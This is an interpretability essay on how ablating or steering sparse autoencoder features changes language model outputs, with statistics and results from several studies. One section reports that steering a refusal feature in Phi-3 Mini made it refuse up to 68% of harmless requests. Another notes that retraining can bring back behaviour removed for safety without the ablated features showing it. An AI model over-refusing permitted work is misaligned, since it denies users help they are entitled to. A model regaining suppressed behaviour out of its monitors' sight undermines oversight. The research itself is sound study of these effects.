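Suppose a token's logit change has a spread of 0.5 from pass to pass and no consistent direction. The average over 400 passes will typically miss zero by the standard error:

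```
0.5 / √400 = 0.025
```

For a single token chosen in advance, an average of 0.11 would be strong evidence of a real effect, because it is more than four standard errors from zero. But someone who searches the whole vocabulary for the largest averages is choosing from about 50,000. If these varied independently, the largest would be about 4.4 standard errors from zero by chance alone, which is also 0.11.

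The logits don't vary independently. GPT-2-small computes them all from one vector of 768 numbers, so the logits of tokens with similar unembedding directions rise and fall together. This tends to make the largest average that arises by chance somewhat smaller than it would be if the logits were independent. It also makes noise look meaningful, because when one token reaches the top of the list by chance, related tokens often do too.

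The example also doesn't show what produces a spread of 0.5, though only passes where the ablated feature is active can contribute to it. The table shows four patterns that could produce a noisy average over 400 passes. For the KL column, the token has a probability of 10% and no other logit changes.

| Change in the token's logit | Signed mean | Mean absolute change | Mean KL |
|---|---|---|---|
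| 0.5 up or down at random, in every pass | about 0.025 from zero | 0.5 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 up in one kind of text, 0.5 down in another, equally common | about 0.025 from zero | 0.5 | 0.011 |
| 2.5 up or down at random in 4% of passes, otherwise none | about 0.025 from zero | 0.1 | 0.013 |
| 2 down in 1% of passes, otherwise none | about −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

The signed means are all about the same size. Mean KL is nearly the same in the first and third rows, although 96% of passes in the third don't change at all. The first two rows match in every column, and even a full histogram of the changes would look the same for both. But in the second row, the feature has a regular effect that depends on context, and only sorting the passes by kind of text would reveal it.

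The last row is a strong effect, since a fall of 2 logits cuts a token's odds by a factor of about seven. Averaged over all 400 passes, the fall is only 0.02. Suppose the token's logit also varies for other reasons, such as other active features in the same path, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The largest of 50,000 averages would then reach 0.11 by chance, and it would take about 14,000 passes for the effect to stand out from the rest of the vocabulary. But if the researcher knew which 4 of the 400 passes had the feature active, those 4 alone would give an average of −2 with a standard error of 0.25.

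So "a layer of noise" could be sampling error around no consistent effect, a strong effect in a few snippets, or an effect that changes with context. Udell later remarked that his results become cleaner at scale. This best fits a strong effect in a few snippets, since a larger sample reduces the noise but not a rare, consistent effect. It counts somewhat against a context-dependent effect as the full explanation, because effects that cancel in a small sample should also cancel in a large one.

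### The same feature in different contexts

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how often a feature has the same effect in different contexts. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, removes one feature wherever it is active and compares the resulting changes in the logits. They applied it to the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using three SAEs with about 65,000 features each: a ReLU SAE, a TopK SAE and a Matryoshka BatchTopK SAE. (The last is a BatchTopK variant.)

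For each context, they ran the later layers on the SAE's full reconstruction and then on the reconstruction without the feature. Both runs leave out the reconstruction error. The difference between the two sets of logits is a vector with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. They scaled each of these vectors to length 1 and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of contexts.

This agreement score is 1 if removing the feature always pushes the logits in the same direction, and about 0 if the directions are unrelated. It also determines how much of the effect survives in a signed mean. For n effects of length 1, the length of their average is:

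```
√( (1 + (n − 1) × agreement) / n )
```

Hoang and colleagues used at most 64 contexts per feature. With 64 contexts, the average keeps 90% of the original length if the agreement is 0.8, 71% if it is 0.5, and 12.5% if there is no agreement. In that last case, the average would keep shrinking with more contexts.

A feature's effects were called a "directed ray" if the score was at least 0.8. Effects with lower scores were tested for other patterns, such as a single line along which the effect points both ways, or a small number of shared directions. The analysis required at least eight contexts with a measurable effect.

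The features came from two sources. Most were features that help Gemma 2 2B store which country a city is in, chosen with RAVEL, a test of whether one can change a single fact about an entity without changing others. The rest were active in almost every example of a task that the model has to work out from the prompt. There were four such tasks:

- copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a random sequence
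- giving the label that the prompt assigns to certain trigger words
- applying a made-up rule, such as "every storpist is a stopin"
- translating a word in the format of earlier examples

The table shows how the features divided. The last row combines all three SAEs and counts a feature once for each task in which it was selected.

| Source and SAE | Features | One direction | One line or several separate directions | A few shared dimensions | Diffuse | No pattern assigned |
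|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City facts, ReLU | 7,715 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 61.7% |
| City facts, TopK | 1,167 | 1.2% | 0.9% | 36.3% | 23.7% | 37.8% |
| City facts, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 30.3% | 25.8% | 43.4% |
| Prompt tasks, all SAEs | 239 | 1.3% | 0% | 1.3% | 31.0% | 66.5% |

Removing a feature rarely changed the output in one consistent direction. This happened for 25 of 10,632 features on city facts and 3 of 239 on the prompt tasks. A feature can have the same function on every prompt but affect different tokens. For example, removing a feature that helps with copying lowers the logit for "apple" when the prompt requires "apple", and the logit for "car" when it requires "car". These effects hardly add up in an average because they fall on different tokens.

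These figures don't mean that almost all effects cancel. The threshold of 0.8 is strict, and the counts don't include how many features fell just short of it. A large share of features got no label, which doesn't show that their effects are diffuse. The score also weights every token equally, so two ablations with similar effects on the plausible tokens could get a low score because they affected thousands of implausible ones differently.

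Hoang and colleagues also tested whether the features for the prompt tasks affect the model's answers. They ablated each task's whole set of features at the last position of the prompt, this time keeping the reconstruction error. As a control, they ablated 20 random sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly the features are active. The table gives accuracy after ablating the chosen set, with the average for the random sets in brackets.

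| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7% (98.3%) | 65.1% (95.7%) | 64.3% (95.8%) |
| Labels | 76.5% (93.4%) | 18.4% (93.6%) | 19.9% (94.7%) |
| Made-up rules | 71.3% (94.4%) | 47.1% (95.7%) | 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Translation | 89.9% (98.7%) | 72.9% (98.2%) | 66.0% (97.5%) |

Ablating nine features of the TopK SAE removed most of the model's ability to give the right label. None of the nine shifted the logits in a consistent direction, so a chart of average logit changes might have shown little sign of their importance.

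The random sets also reduced accuracy, by 1.3 to 7.9 percentage points. Hoang and colleagues used only examples that the model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. Any disturbance would make some borderline answers wrong. Without the random sets, a researcher could easily have mistaken a five-point drop for a specific effect.

### Predicting one token in advance

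The signed mean works much better if the researcher predicts beforehand which token will change and in which direction. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to a single word and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangles". They predicted that zero-ablating such a feature would lower the logit of that word.

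They ran each model on 4,096 sequences of OpenWebText, each 128 tokens long, and averaged the change over every position where the feature was active. They left out features with fewer than five such positions. They paired each remaining feature with a control, drawn at random from the same SAE, whose average activation was within a factor of two of the feature's. For each layer, they tested statistically whether the word features lowered their logits more than the controls did.

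With 208 layers to test, about 10 would pass at the usual 5% level even if there were no effect anywhere. Cho and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which works as follows:

1. Sort the 208 p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k / 208.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is below that limit, and accept the first k results.

Under standard assumptions, this keeps the expected share of false positives among the accepted results at or below 5%. Of the 208 layers, 178 passed, so about nine of those might be false positives. Most of the failures were in one small model, Gemma 3 1B, where 9 of 26 layers passed with Gemma Scope SAEs. With another family of SAEs, 18 of 25 layers of the same model passed.

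The correction would be much stricter for Udell's chart. With 50,257 tokens, a lone real effect would need a p-value of about one in a million to pass, which means an average change almost five standard errors from zero. In the example with a standard error of 0.025, that is a change of at least 0.12 logits.

Some of the falls might be due to how Cho and colleagues chose their features. They picked features whose decoder directions point towards a word's embedding, and removing such a direction might lower the word's logit whatever the feature does in the model. To check this, they compared these features with others equally well aligned with an embedding, and the result remained significant in eight of nine cases.

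An effect can pass the test and still be small. With the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, ablations in the last quarter of the layers lowered the predicted word's logit by 0.26 on average, which cuts the word's odds by about 23%. In the first quarter, the average drop was 0.02, or about 2%. Yet by the study's measure, early ablations caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in downstream layers as late ones, so a researcher who tracked only the predicted word would wrongly conclude that early ablations do almost nothing.

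Cho and colleagues also checked whether the model still represented the word right after the ablation, by applying the unembedding directly to the edited residual stream. With SAEs from the Llama Scope collection, the word's rank stayed within about twice its earlier value for 96–98% of features. The share was 62–71% for the Gemma 2 models with Gemma Scope and 27% for the one layer of GPT-2-small they tested. But the Llama Scope SAEs belong to different language models, so the SAEs may not explain the whole difference.

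### Choosing where to measure

An active feature is usually active at many tokens, but researchers often measure its effect only at the token where its activation is highest. Noël points out that the measuring position then depends on the SAE. A second SAE trained on the same model may contain nearly the same feature, but with its highest activation at a different token. The two features may then appear to have different effects only because they were measured at different places in the text.

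Noël trained six SAEs on Gemma 2 2B from the same random starting point, each with one change to the training, such as a lower learning rate or half as many active features. Because of the shared start, feature number 500 should mean roughly the same thing in all six. Yet a feature's highest activation fell on the same token in two SAEs only 13.9% of the time. Picking at random among the tokens where each feature was active would have produced a match 3.5% of the time. Matches were more common between the released Gemma Scope SAEs, but even for nearly identical features they reached only about 60%.

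The choice of token matters because the effect varies widely from token to token. In one analysis, Noël measured KL at up to six tokens per feature in each SAE and divided the variation among its sources. Differences between tokens accounted for 67.4% of the variation, and differences between features for 16.9%. Token position and activation strength explained almost none of the variation between tokens. These figures come from the smallest of three text samples, and each SAE had its own set of tokens, so the exact shares could change under other conditions.

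When Noël measured all six SAEs at the same tokens, their disagreement about individual features fell from 7.6% of the variation to about zero for Gemma 2 2B, and from 11.9% to 2.4% for Gemma 3 1B. Enlarging the sample sixteenfold didn't solve the original problem, because the SAEs' top tokens matched less often when there were more tokens to choose from.

Noël lists five well-known papers that report single-feature ablations without fully stating where they measured the effect. One is by Cho and colleagues, although they do state that they average over all active positions. Their result therefore doesn't depend on a single token, but the average hides how much the effect varies between tokens.

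For Udell's question, this means a feature's effect on its best example poorly predicts its effect on random text. The effect could be quite different on a snippet that activates the feature weakly or in an unusual context.

Noël also ablated a feature at one token in Gemma 2 2B and compared KL three tokens later with KL at that token. The ratio was 0.38 for layer 5 and 0.36 for layer 12, but only 0.08 for layer 19 and 0.02 for layer 24. Ablations in the earlier layers therefore substantially affect later predictions, including any at tokens where the feature is inactive, and measuring KL only at the ablated token would miss this effect.

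Averaging over features can mislead as much as averaging over passes. In samples of 300 features from nine Gemma Scope SAEs, the largest effect was 33 to 464 times the median, and the top 5% of features accounted for 36% to 73% of the total effect. The mean side effect may therefore reflect a few unusual features rather than a typical one.

Noël withdrew several claims. Some effects were statistically significant on 96 sequences of 512 tokens each, held up in subsets of the data and had a plausible explanation, but disappeared on 384 sequences. Udell's few hundred short snippets contained far less text than even the smaller of these samples.

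### A test that could settle the question

A better version of Udell's test would begin by recording every ablated feature's activation at every position, in both the normal and the ablated run. One can then sort the positions into four groups:

| Activation in the normal run | Expected result | If the result differs |
|---|---|---|
| No ablated feature active here or earlier | Identical logits | The code has a fault or performs some other operation |
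| Active earlier, but not here | Possible change, carried by attention | No change means that later layers did not pass the effect on |
| Active here, and the label fits | The predicted change | The label or the supposed function is wrong |
| Active here, but the label does not fit | Little change, if the feature is a separate unit | The label is too narrow, or there is crosstalk |

The first group comes first because checking it requires no statistics. The logits should match exactly, provided both runs use the same batch size and numerical precision, since changing either can alter the rounding. A single unexplained difference would show that the ablation run did something other than set inactive features to zero.

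The other groups need a baseline. The researcher would compare each ablation with ablations of perhaps 20 random sets of other features, as Hoang and colleagues did. These features would be active at the same tokens, in the same layers and with similar strength. As a second comparison, subtracting random vectors of the same length would show how much of the disturbance any edit of that size would cause.

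To find out which tokens change consistently, one could pick the ten tokens with the largest average changes in half of the snippets and test only those in the other half, which means making ten comparisons there instead of 50,000. When calculating the standard error, one should count each snippet as one observation, because neighbouring positions in a snippet share text and earlier activations.

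The results should include the mean, median and upper percentiles of KL, and the share of exact zeros. Each should be given separately for every group and every feature, next to the same figures for the random sets. One can also recompute the averages without the most extreme feature. When Noël left out one of 240 features, a ratio of variances fell from 42 to 7.

If ablation disturbs the last group more than the random sets do, the feature has an effect there that you wouldn't expect from its label. To see whether crosstalk is responsible, the researcher could look in those snippets for a pattern that the label doesn't cover. The researcher could also rerun the ablation with the layer-normalisation factors held at their normal values. Any change that disappears came from rescaling, not from overlapping directions.

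Memory, which limited Udell's check, should not be an obstacle. Storing every logit for 400 snippets of 50 tokens takes about 4 gigabytes per run, but storing the KL takes only one number per position. The program can compute the KL for each snippet and discard the logits before moving on to the next.

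## Measured side effects of intervening on features

Zero-ablating a feature can cause side effects only where the feature is active. Their size depends partly on how much a change along one direction affects other features, which researchers can measure by steering.

### Steering 300 features in each of four models

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether one can predict a feature's side effects without intervening on it. The study covered 300 features each in GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For GPT-2-small it used Bloom's SAEs. The procedure for each feature was:

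1. Choose 48-token passages from Wikipedia. Some activate the feature most strongly, some are random, and in some the feature is weakly active or inactive.
2. Add the feature's decoder direction, multiplied by 1.0, to the residual stream at the last token.
3. Run the later layers and apply a second SAE further on, two layers later in GPT-2-small.
4. From a fixed panel of frequently active features in the second SAE, count those whose activation moved by more than 0.05.

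An average active feature in Bloom's layer 6 SAE has a strength of about 2.7, so ablating one would change the residual stream nearly three times as much as this push did.

Duan then compared the counts with several properties of the features, including "decoder crowding", a feature's average overlap with its closest neighbours. Mean crowding in GPT-2-small was 0.39. The largest overlap for a random direction in a space of that size would be expected to be only about 0.15, so many features have at least a few close neighbours. More crowded features tended to disturb more of the later features, with a rank correlation of 0.466, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that both measures put the features in the same order.

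The relation did not hold in every model. To compare models, Duan fitted a regression to four-fifths of the features, used it to predict the counts for the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured counts. "Geometry" includes crowding, the lengths of the encoder and decoder vectors, and the angle between them.

| Information used | GPT-2-small | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
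|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Direct effect of the direction on the logits | 0.06 | 0.59 | −0.04 | 0.51 |
| Usual activation strength | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Everything except activation strength | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

In Duan's experiments, geometry predicted side effects well in GPT-2-small and Llama but barely at all in Pythia-70M, where the direct effect on the logits was the best predictor. Crowding alone scored 0.43 in GPT-2-small, −0.05 in Pythia-70M and 0.17 in Gemma. The four cases also differ in SAE type and in the depth at which Duan intervened, so it is unclear which difference matters. Overlap therefore helps to explain the spread of side effects in the model Udell studied, but it may not do so in other models.

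In a second experiment, Duan used geometry to pick 32 GPT-2-small features that should steer cleanly and 32 that should not, added 32 random ones, and steered them all on new passages. Features in the first group still moved 12.1 later features on average, about a fifth fewer than the 15.1 moved by those in the second group. The random features moved 13.8.

The model's predictions hardly changed. For all three groups, the average KL divergence between the predictions with and without steering rounds to 0.000. The whole vector of logit changes had a length of about 3.6 for the random group. Spread over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, that gives:

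```
typical change per logit = 3.6 / √50,257 ≈ 0.016
```

Intervening on a feature can disturb many later features while leaving the model's output almost the same. Researchers will therefore report widespread crosstalk if they count disturbed features, but almost none if they measure the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the intervention.

Duan's results combine the three kinds of passage, so they don't show how much of the spread occurred where the feature was inactive and zero-ablation would have changed nothing. On the other passages, ablation would have pushed in the opposite direction and by a different amount each time. Rescaling Duan's counts to estimate the effects of ablation would be risky, because removing a feature can do more damage than adding the same amount of it.

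### Reducing the overlap

If overlap causes side effects, then making the directions more nearly perpendicular should reduce them. Miller and colleagues tried this. Their motivation was the theorem that limits how far the output after a real intervention can depart from the output after an ideal one. Suppose that K features are active at a time, chosen at random, and that their activations are independent, average zero and have variance σ². The limit then becomes:

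```
average squared difference ≤ ½ A² (n − 1) μ (K σ² + δ²)
```

Here n is the number of features, μ is their average squared overlap, δ is the size of the intervention, and A measures how strongly the output can respond to the features. The term K σ² comes from interference that is present without the intervention, and δ² comes from the intervention. If K = 50 features are active and the intervention is as large as a typical activation (δ = σ), it raises the limit by 2%. Halving μ would halve both contributions.

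Real SAE features violate several of these assumptions. Their activations are never negative, so they can't average zero, and related features tend to be active together. The theorem also assumes that the features reconstruct the residual stream exactly, but real SAEs have some reconstruction error. The theorem is therefore a reason to try lowering overlap, but not a way to estimate how much that will help.

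Miller and colleagues took an SAE with 65,536 features for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and trained four versions of it further, one without a penalty and three with increasing penalties on the squared overlaps between decoder directions. They then placed each version inside the model, so that later layers received only its reconstruction. They fixed the decoder and fine-tuned the rest on mathematics problems so that the model could adapt to the new directions.

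In one experiment, researchers tried to swap names in a model's answers to word problems, using 12 features for male first names and 30 problems about men. Whenever the feature for the original name was active, they set it to zero and set the feature for another name to 200. Testing every ordered pair of names on every problem gave 3,960 cases. An ideal swap would change, for example, "Mike" to "Jason" throughout the answer and leave the arithmetic unchanged.

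The new name appeared in 62.2% of the answers without the penalty and in 74.9% with the strongest penalty. Accuracy on the problems did not differ significantly between the four versions. The original name almost always disappeared, whatever the penalty, as long as the replacement feature was strong enough. So in Gemma, lower overlap helped more with inserting a name than with removing one.

An answer can contain the right name but differ from the original in other ways, so Miller and colleagues also measured those differences. In the table, "text kept" is the share of the original answer's tokens that reappear in the same order after the swap. "Feature change" compares which features the model used in the two answers, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL divergence that is zero when they match. A clean intervention should have high "text kept" and low "feature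 change". The animal and location columns come from similar swaps on smaller sets of problems.

| Penalty | Names: text kept | Names: feature change | Animals: text kept | Animals: feature change | Locations: text kept | Locations: feature change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.763 | 0.222 | 0.761 | 0.259 | 0.898 | 0.236 |
| Weak | 0.746 | 0.254 | 0.793 | 0.243 | 0.894 | 0.246 |
| Medium | 0.730 | 0.235 | 0.797 | 0.229 | 0.871 | 0.251 |
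| Strong | 0.773 | 0.214 | 0.819 | 0.246 | 0.894 | 0.182 |

For names, the strong penalty gave slightly better results than no penalty, but the weak and medium penalties gave worse ones. If overlap were the main cause of the unwanted changes, they should have decreased steadily as the penalty rose. The text kept did rise steadily for animals but not for locations. (The paper's discussion reports a significant improvement in text kept for locations, but its own figures show the improvement for animals.)

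With the strong penalty, the SAE also used only about two-thirds as many features as without it, so some of the benefit may have come from using fewer features rather than from the smaller overlaps. Miller and colleagues trained one SAE per penalty, so their confidence intervals account for variation between test problems but not between training runs. They got a similar result for name insertion in a second model, Llama 3.2 1B. In that model, the two stronger penalties also made it easier to remove the original name, which is closer to ablation than inserting a name is.

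Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, also penalise high cosine similarity between features while training an SAE, to reduce absorption, in which a specific feature takes over from a general one, and "feature composition", in which two independent features merge into one. Either could make an ablation look messier than it should. For example, ablating a merged feature for "red" and "car" removes both concepts, although the language model may represent them separately. In that case the crosstalk comes from the SAE, and a better SAE could remove it without changing the model.

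Miller and colleagues apply their penalty to all features and also fine-tune the language model, so their results don't show what an SAE with less overlapping features would achieve on an unmodified model.

### Side effects on general ability

Stronger steering can noticeably worsen a model's performance on tasks unrelated to the feature. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmful requests. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after the sixth layer. To find candidates, they recorded which features were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. They then raised the activation of each candidate separately and kept the feature that most reliably increased refusals.

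During the tests, the researchers clamped this feature, holding its activation at a fixed value regardless of the text. They kept the SAE's reconstruction error, so the damage did not come from replacing the stream with an imperfect copy. Besides refusals, they measured accuracy on exam questions (MMLU), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

| Measure | No steering | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 |
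|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The refusals of harmless requests could be an exaggerated form of the intended effect. The lower test scores are harder to explain that way, because O'Brien and colleagues found no test question that the steered model had refused. On MMLU, which offers four choices, the model picked C much more often than any other answer.

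Clamping a feature related to Western philosophy also lowered the scores, in some cases by more than clamping the refusal feature did, so the damage isn't specific to safety features. Steering a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B had a similar effect, with MMLU accuracy falling from 68.0% to 59.1%. Steering a model far enough in almost any direction will harm it, so one can't conclude from these results that refusal or philosophy is especially entangled with mathematics. Comparing these features with random vectors of the same length would help distinguish the two explanations.

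This evidence also applies only indirectly to ablation, because clamping a feature at 10 adds ten times its decoder direction to text where the feature is inactive. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags a request as potentially harmful, which would avoid steering on ordinary text.

Unlearning, the attempt to delete dangerous knowledge from a model, is closer to the use RogerDearnaley had in mind. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tested it on biology questions in two small Gemma models. Zeroing features was ineffective, so they scaled the activations to negative values, which pushes the residual stream in the direction opposite to the feature's. Changing single biology features removed some of the knowledge with little effect on other subjects. Changing several at once removed more,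 but the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing unlearning method.

Negative scaling, like zeroing, leaves an inactive feature at zero, so any harm to the model's performance on unrelated text must have come from chosen features that were active somewhere in that text. The features' labels could be too narrow, as when a feature labelled "biology" is also active on text about chemistry or cooking.

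In a different setting, ablating many features improved a classifier. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained the classifier to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it learned to rely on gender. In their method, SHIFT, a person inspects the features that most affect the classifier and ablates those that seem irrelevant to the task. Ablating the gender-related features made the classifier much better at recognising professions in balanced data.

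SHIFT doesn't test the ablation of inactive features, because the features it ablated were active and the classifier was using them, even though they were irrelevant to the intended task. It does show that one can remove a group of features without destroying other information in the residual stream. If crosstalk had spread the damage evenly across the residual stream, the classifier should have lost its ability to identify professions along with gender. But a classifier with two possible answers can stay accurate despite many small errors that would show up in a language model's full range of predictions.

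### Directions that matter while the feature is inactive

An ablation can have no side effects on a text even when the model uses the feature's direction there. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, shows this in a toy network whose true features are known. The network had to store 32 features in eight dimensions. It dropped the ten least important and stored the other 22 in superposition. Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on the network's activations. For each true feature, Bal found the SAE direction with the highest absolute cosine similarity and counted it as a match if that similarity was at least 0.90.

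All 22 true features had a matching SAE feature, even in a poor SAE. But in the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matching features were never active when the true feature was present, compared with two in a good SAE. Bal calls these features causally inert because ablating them has no effect.

Part of the explanation lies in how small networks pack features together. As described earlier, a network can save space by putting two features in opposite directions. Suppose feature A adds (1, 0) to the stream, feature B adds (−1, 0), and the SAE has learned only the first direction:

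```
A present with strength 3:  x = (3, 0)     SAE activation = ReLU(3)  = 3
B present with strength 3:  x = (−3, 0)    SAE activation = ReLU(−3) = 0
```

The SAE's direction matches B perfectly except for its sign. But the SAE feature is inactive when B is present, so zero-ablation leaves the stream at (−3, 0). Removing the direction from the stream would delete B completely, and steering by −2 would strengthen it to (−5, 0). Bal found five such opposite pairs, where steering had a strong and specific effect on a feature, but ablation through the same SAE direction had exactly zero effect.

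The poor SAE had a second cause because it used TopK, which keeps only the largest activations. The matching feature could therefore stay at zero when other features had larger activations. Better training can reduce this problem, but the problem with opposite pairs also occurred in the good SAE. Both differ from absorption, which requires one feature to be a special case of another.

Bal also checked one of Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2-small against 83 hand-written concepts. Only seven had a close enough match, and one of those matches was inert. With so few cases, the true share of inert matches could be close to zero or more than half. A few SAE directions were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, so finding the nearest direction is a poor way to choose which feature to ablate.

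Because of opposite pairs, removing a feature's whole direction or steering along it may be unsafe even when ablating the feature has no effect.

### Ablating many features at once

RogerDearnaley expected the noise to grow as a developer ablated more circuits. Under zero-ablation, inactive features add no noise, however many are ablated. The noise depends on the number of ablated features active at the same token, which is usually much smaller than the total number ablated.

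In the sparsest of Bloom's SAEs, an average feature is active on about 0.05% of tokens. If features and tokens were independent, ablating a set of such features would directly affect the following shares of ordinary text:

| Features ablated | Tokens with at least one active | 50-token snippets with at least one active |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 22% |
| 100 | 5% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 39% | nearly 100% |

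Activations cluster, so the true shares of affected tokens and snippets are probably lower. Up to about 100 features, most affected tokens have only one ablated feature active. In that range, adding features disturbs more tokens but doesn't make the disturbance at each one much larger, so the average KL over all tokens grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. The share of affected snippets rises faster than the share of affected tokens only because each snippet contains 50 tokens.

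The combined size of the change starts to matter when several ablated features are active together. If k of them are active with equal strength f and their average overlap is c, the change in the stream has this length:

```
length = f × √( k + k (k − 1) c )
```

The first term under the root comes from each feature separately and the second from their overlaps. The length grows with the square root of k when the features are perpendicular, because the second term is then zero, and in proportion to k when they are parallel (c = 1). The table shows the length for features of strength 3.

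| Ablated features active at the token | Perpendicular | Average overlap 0.1 | Average overlap 0.5 | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 7.9 | 11.6 | 15 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 13.1 | 22.2 | 30 |
| 25 | 15.0 | 27.7 | 54.1 | 75 |

Even with an average overlap of 0.1, the second term exceeds the first once more than 11 ablated features are active. A developer trying to remove one kind of behaviour would probably choose related features, which tend to overlap and be active together. Testing a random set of the same size may therefore underestimate the damage.

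When an intervention changes the activations only slightly, KL divergence grows with the square of the change's length. If the later layers respond about equally to each direction, intervening on k features raises KL in proportion to k when the features are perpendicular and to k² when they are parallel. Independent noise therefore still accumulates, but more slowly than noise that always points the same way.

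These rules hold only while the later layers respond smoothly, and the refusal experiment suggests that they don't always do so. When O'Brien and colleagues raised the clamp from 10 to 12, the change to the residual stream on text without the feature grew by a fifth, but the drop in MMLU accuracy more than tripled, from 10.2 to 32.8 percentage points. If damage had grown with the square of the change, the drop would have risen by only 44%, to about 15 points. Accuracy is a different measure from KL divergence, but the jump fits the idea that later layers dampen disturbances only up to a certain size.

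In the random controls of Elazar and colleagues, damage also grew faster than the number of directions removed. Removing twelve times as many random directions from BERT's vectors (264 instead of 22) lowered accuracy about thirty times as much. But that experiment removed whole directions on every token, so zero-ablating the same number of features should do less harm.

Direct evidence on SAE features is more limited. Farrell and colleagues found larger side effects when they changed several features instead of one, but those were related biology features. Hoang and colleagues found small losses from ablating matched random sets in Gemma 2 2B. This confirms that ablating unrelated active features does some damage, but it doesn't show how the damage grows with the number of features ablated. A better test would ablate random sets of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 features and plot the KL on ordinary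 text against both the total number ablated and the number active at each token. Comparing these sets with groups of related features would show how much of the growth comes from overlap.

### Repair by further training

SHIFT also includes a small example of the repair by further training that RogerDearnaley suggested. When Marks and colleagues retrained the classifier on the ablated activations, its accuracy on professions improved further. This suggests that useful information had survived the ablations but the old classifier was not using it correctly. However, retraining a binary classifier is much easier than repairing a language model.

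Miller and colleagues passed Gemma 2 2B's residual stream through an SAE with only 20 active features per token, then trained small additions to the model's weights for one pass over a large set of mathematics problems. The models solved a similar share of test problems whether or not the SAE's feature directions had been pushed apart. So a language model can adapt to a substantial and permanent change in its residual stream. But the training also taught the models the kind of problem used to test them, so the experiment can't separate adapting to the SAE from getting better at such problems. It is also unclear how well the models would have done on other text.

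After an ablation meant to make a model safer, further training may bring back the unwanted behaviour. Training rewards better predictions, so if that behaviour helped the model predict its training text, the model may learn to produce it again through other features. Someone who monitored only the ablated features would not notice, because those features would still read zero after every edit. After this training, a developer would need to test whether the model's predictions on unrelated text have recovered and whether the unwanted behaviour has returned.

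## Whether features are independent units

Researchers can mean at least four things when they call SAE features independent. The table gives a test for each meaning, where "dictionary" means an SAE's whole set of features.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Features occur independently in text | Count how often two features are active together and compare this with the product of their separate rates |
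| Their directions are orthogonal | Compute the cosines between decoder directions |
| Their effects add | Ablate two features separately, then together, and compare the joint effect with the sum |
| The dictionary is the one right decomposition | Train more SAEs on the same model, with other random starting points or sizes, and check whether the same features return |

Real features are often not statistically independent. Two independent features that are each active on 1% of tokens would be active together on about 100 tokens in a million, and features for related words will easily exceed that. They may still be good units, because a model could store and use "rain" and "umbrella" separately even though they often occur together.

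The third claim matters most for ablation. Miller and colleagues start from the principle of independent causal mechanisms, under which changing one part of a system neither affects the other parts nor gives information about them. For ablation, this means that removing feature B should have the same effect whether or not feature A has already been removed. In other words, the two effects should add.

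### Overlap and additivity come apart

If every step after the SAE were linear, the effect of ablating two features together would equal the sum of their separate effects, however much their directions overlapped. In the earlier example with an overlap of 0.6, ablating feature 1 lowered the reading along feature 2's direction by 1.2. Ablating feature 2 would lower it by 5, and ablating both would lower it by 6.2.

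A threshold can also keep overlapping features apart, as long as they rarely occur together. Suppose a neuron detects feature 1 by reading along its direction and subtracting 3.2, and both features have strength 5 when active:

```
only feature 1 active:   ReLU(5 − 3.2)      = 1.8
only feature 2 active:   ReLU(3 − 3.2)      = 0
both active:             ReLU(5 + 3 − 3.2)  = 4.8
```

Ablating feature 2 lowers this neuron's output from 4.8 to 1.8 when both features are active, but doesn't affect the neuron when feature 2 is active alone.

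Perpendicular features, on the other hand, can interact if a later component depends on both. Let A and B be perpendicular features with strengths 4 and 3, and consider three components that could read them:

| Component's output | Normal | Fall without A | Fall without B | Sum of falls | Fall without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B (linear) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| ReLU(A + B − 5) (needs both) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
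| A + B, but at most 3 (either is enough) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | +3 |

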